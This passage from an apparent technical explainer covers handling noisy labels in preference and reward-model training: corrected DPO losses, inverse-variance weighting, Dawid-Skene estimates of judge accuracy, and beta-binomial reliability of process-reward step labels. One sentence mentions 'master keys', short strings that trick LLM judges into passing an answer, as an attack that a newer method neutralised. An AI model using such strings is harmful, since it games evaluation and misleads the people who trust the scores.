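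Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. This is 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

In their main experiment, GPT-2 Large completed the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true preferences for 10,000 pairs. They flipped 40% of the labels and trained for 1,000 steps. The trained models' reviews had an average sentiment score of 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing. DPO on clean labels also scored 0.99. When they instead fitted a reward model to the pairs and trained a policy on its rewards, the scores were 0.94 with the correction, 0.78 without it and 0.87 with label smoothing.

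The task was easier than most preference learning because the experiment excluded near-ties and depended on a single property, sentiment. On a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the corrected method, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

The corrected loss has a drawback for logs with frozen noise. Its push towards each recorded winner never fades, whereas DPO's push weakens as the reward gap widens. Over repeated passes, it could therefore make a model memorise wrong labels faster than DPO would. The film-review experiment made only 1.6 passes over its data, so it did not test this severely.

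Overestimating the flip rate causes a similar problem. If A wins 85% of the recorded comparisons and the developer assumes 20% flips, the implied true win rate is (0.85 − 0.2)/0.6, or 108%. The best-fitting gap is then infinite, even with unlimited data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose the flip rate by cross-validation.

A single flip rate is also unrealistic, because scoring noise reverses close comparisons far more often than clear ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a later study of preference-based training in which errors depended on features of the outputs. These errors significantly harmed a leading noise-robust method in some settings, and a method with no explicit correction often did better.

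Using a separate flip rate for each kind of pair also gives the least informative pairs the most influence, unless the developer accounts for their variance. The correction divides by 0.9 for clear pairs with a flip rate of 5%, but by 0.1 for close pairs with a flip rate of 45%.

### Weighting scores by their noise

Developers can also use the inverse-variance weights described earlier to fit a value estimate, which then minimises

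sum of (prediction − recorded score)² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the noise variance of output i. With noise standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.4 points, the steadier score counts 49 times as much. For the close and clear pairs above, the corrected labels have variances of 24.75 and 0.06, so a clear pair would count about 420 times as much as a close one.

Such extreme weights are rarely sensible for a value estimate, because it cannot predict expected scores perfectly even without noise. If its typical error is 1 point, the variances become 1.04 and 2.96, and the steadier score should count only 2.8 times as much as the other. If the noisiest scores belong to the hardest problems, weighting also makes the model learn least about those problems.

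One score per output does not show how much noise that output's scores have. If similar answers usually score 5 and one scores 9, it may be an unusually good answer with a steady score or an ordinary answer with a noisy one. A second grading gives an unbiased estimate of the noise variance, which is half the squared difference between the two scores. But for normal noise, the standard error of that estimate is 141% of the true variance, and it is still 47% with ten gradings. It is more practical to regrade a sample and estimate one variance for each type of task or range of scores, which assumes that outputs in the same group have similar noise.

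### Inferring accuracy from disagreement

When several evaluators grade the same outputs, a latent-variable model can estimate their error rates without any correct labels. The classic version comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), who studied clinicians' assessments of the same patients. It treats the correct label of each item as unknown and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each possible label from the evaluators' verdicts and their current error rates.
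2. Re-estimate each evaluator's error rates, using those probabilities in place of correct labels.

A simple case shows why disagreement is informative. Suppose three judges make independent errors and each is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. If judges 1 and 2 have accuracies a₁ and a₂, then

(2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1) = 2 × (share of verdicts on which they agree) − 1

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, where a₁ is judge 1's accuracy, so judge 1 is 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. The solution assumes that most judges are better than chance, since three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates.

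One verdict per output is not enough to estimate an evaluator's error rates. A pass rate of 45% could come from a perfect evaluator and a log in which 45% of outputs are good, or from a log in which half are good and an evaluator that fails 20% of good outputs and passes 10% of bad ones. Repeated verdicts from the same evaluator don't solve this problem, because they cannot reveal its persistent errors.

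The formula's main weakness is that it assumes judges make independent errors. Suppose judges 1 and 2 always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while judge 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The formula would rate the first two as 100% accurate and judge 3 as 66% accurate. Real judges do share many errors, which is why the panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes.

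Newer models are designed to account for errors that judges share. One of these models beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two "master keys", short strings that trick judges into passing an answer. In another study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel of judges and one with independent errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy with reinforcement learning.

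### Reliability of labels for reasoning steps

For labels on reasoning steps, the data do support a model of the noise. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Developers can label a step automatically by having a language model continue the solution from that point several times and counting how many continuations reach the correct answer.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied a dataset of 565,096 solutions to visual problems, with about 3.17 million steps and 16 continuations per step. The usual rule labels a step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If each continuation has a 5% chance of success, the step has a 56% chance of being labelled correct.

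They model the counts with a beta-binomial distribution. Each step has an unknown success probability r, which varies between steps according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Given r, the number of successes is binomial. After k successes in N continuations, the updated distribution of r is

Beta(a + k, b + N − k)

The table shows how reliable a positive label is after 16 continuations, assuming all values of r were equally likely beforehand (a = b = 1). The 20% threshold is only an example.

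| Successes | Average estimate of r | Chance that r is below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 88% |
| 2 | 17% | 69% |
| 4 | 28% | 24% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.3% |

A developer can estimate a and b from the spread of counts across the dataset. This would be impossible with one continuation per step, because the chance of success would be a/(a + b) and all pairs of a and b with the same ratio would fit equally well. The same applies to a log with one pass/fail verdict per output.

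*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) builds the beta-binomial model into training. Its reward model predicts an average success probability and a concentration, which expresses how certain that average is. If the average is 50% and the concentration is very high, the probability of eight successes in 16 attempts is about 20%, and the probability of none is 1 in 65,536. With the same average and a concentration of 2, every count from 0 to 16 has a probability of 1 in 17. Training on the counts therefore favours a high concentration only when the counts are close to what the predicted average implies.

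*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains directly on the share of successful continuations and treats values near 0.5 as uncertain. An ordinary soft label like this does not include the number of attempts. One success in two attempts and 50 in 100 therefore produce the same label, although the second is much better evidence that the true success rate is near 0.5.

### Two trials of noisy step labels

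Li and colleagues used reliability to select training data. Their score for a solution is

[p(1 − p) + 0.05] × R

where p is the share of steps with positive labels and R is the average success rate of those steps. It favours solutions that contain both good and bad steps and whose positive labels are reliable. The results below are F1 scores against human labels, a measure of accuracy that balances missed errors against false alarms.

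| Training data | InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Random 10% | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Selected 10% | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Random 25% | 63.4 | 64.4 |
| Selected 25% | 65.5 | 65.5 |

Selecting solutions by both criteria worked well, but selecting by reliability alone did not. With InternVL and 25% of the data, selecting the solutions with the highest R scored 62.8, slightly below random selection. Selecting only for a mix of good and bad steps scored 64.7.

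Two other results suggest that random error in the counts was not the main problem. Requiring at least two or three successes for a positive label should have removed unreliable labels, but it lowered InternVL's score from 65.1 to 64.3 and 63.0 respectively. Training on success rates instead of hard labels lowered it to 61.5. Li and colleagues think these soft labels encourage the model to fit sampling noise. The difference between success and correctness may matter more. A correct step in a hard problem can have a low success rate, and both changes make such a step look wrong.

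*SCAN* (2025) explains that this error persists because the counts measure how likely one particular model is to finish the solution from a given step, which depends on that model's ability. More continuations would measure the same thing more precisely. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found that labels based on these counts differed considerably from human labels, however many continuations they sampled. Weak models fail after correct steps, while strong models recover from mistakes.

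Xie and colleagues therefore had a language model read each successful continuation. If a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled, they counted the continuation as a failure. They then trained a reward model, replaced any label that differed from its prediction by more than a set amount, and repeated this several times. The training data contained 128,000 solutions with eight continuations per step.

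| Training labels | Average F1 on finding mistakes | Accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After checking for self-correction | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Both stages helped, even though the checks raised label accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3%, measured against human labels for the same type of sampling model. Relabelling assumes that a large disagreement usually means the label is wrong, which is risky when about 30% of labels are wrong and the reward model has learned from them. The practical gain was also limited, since taking the most common answer among the eight solutions was 75.8% accurate without any reward model.
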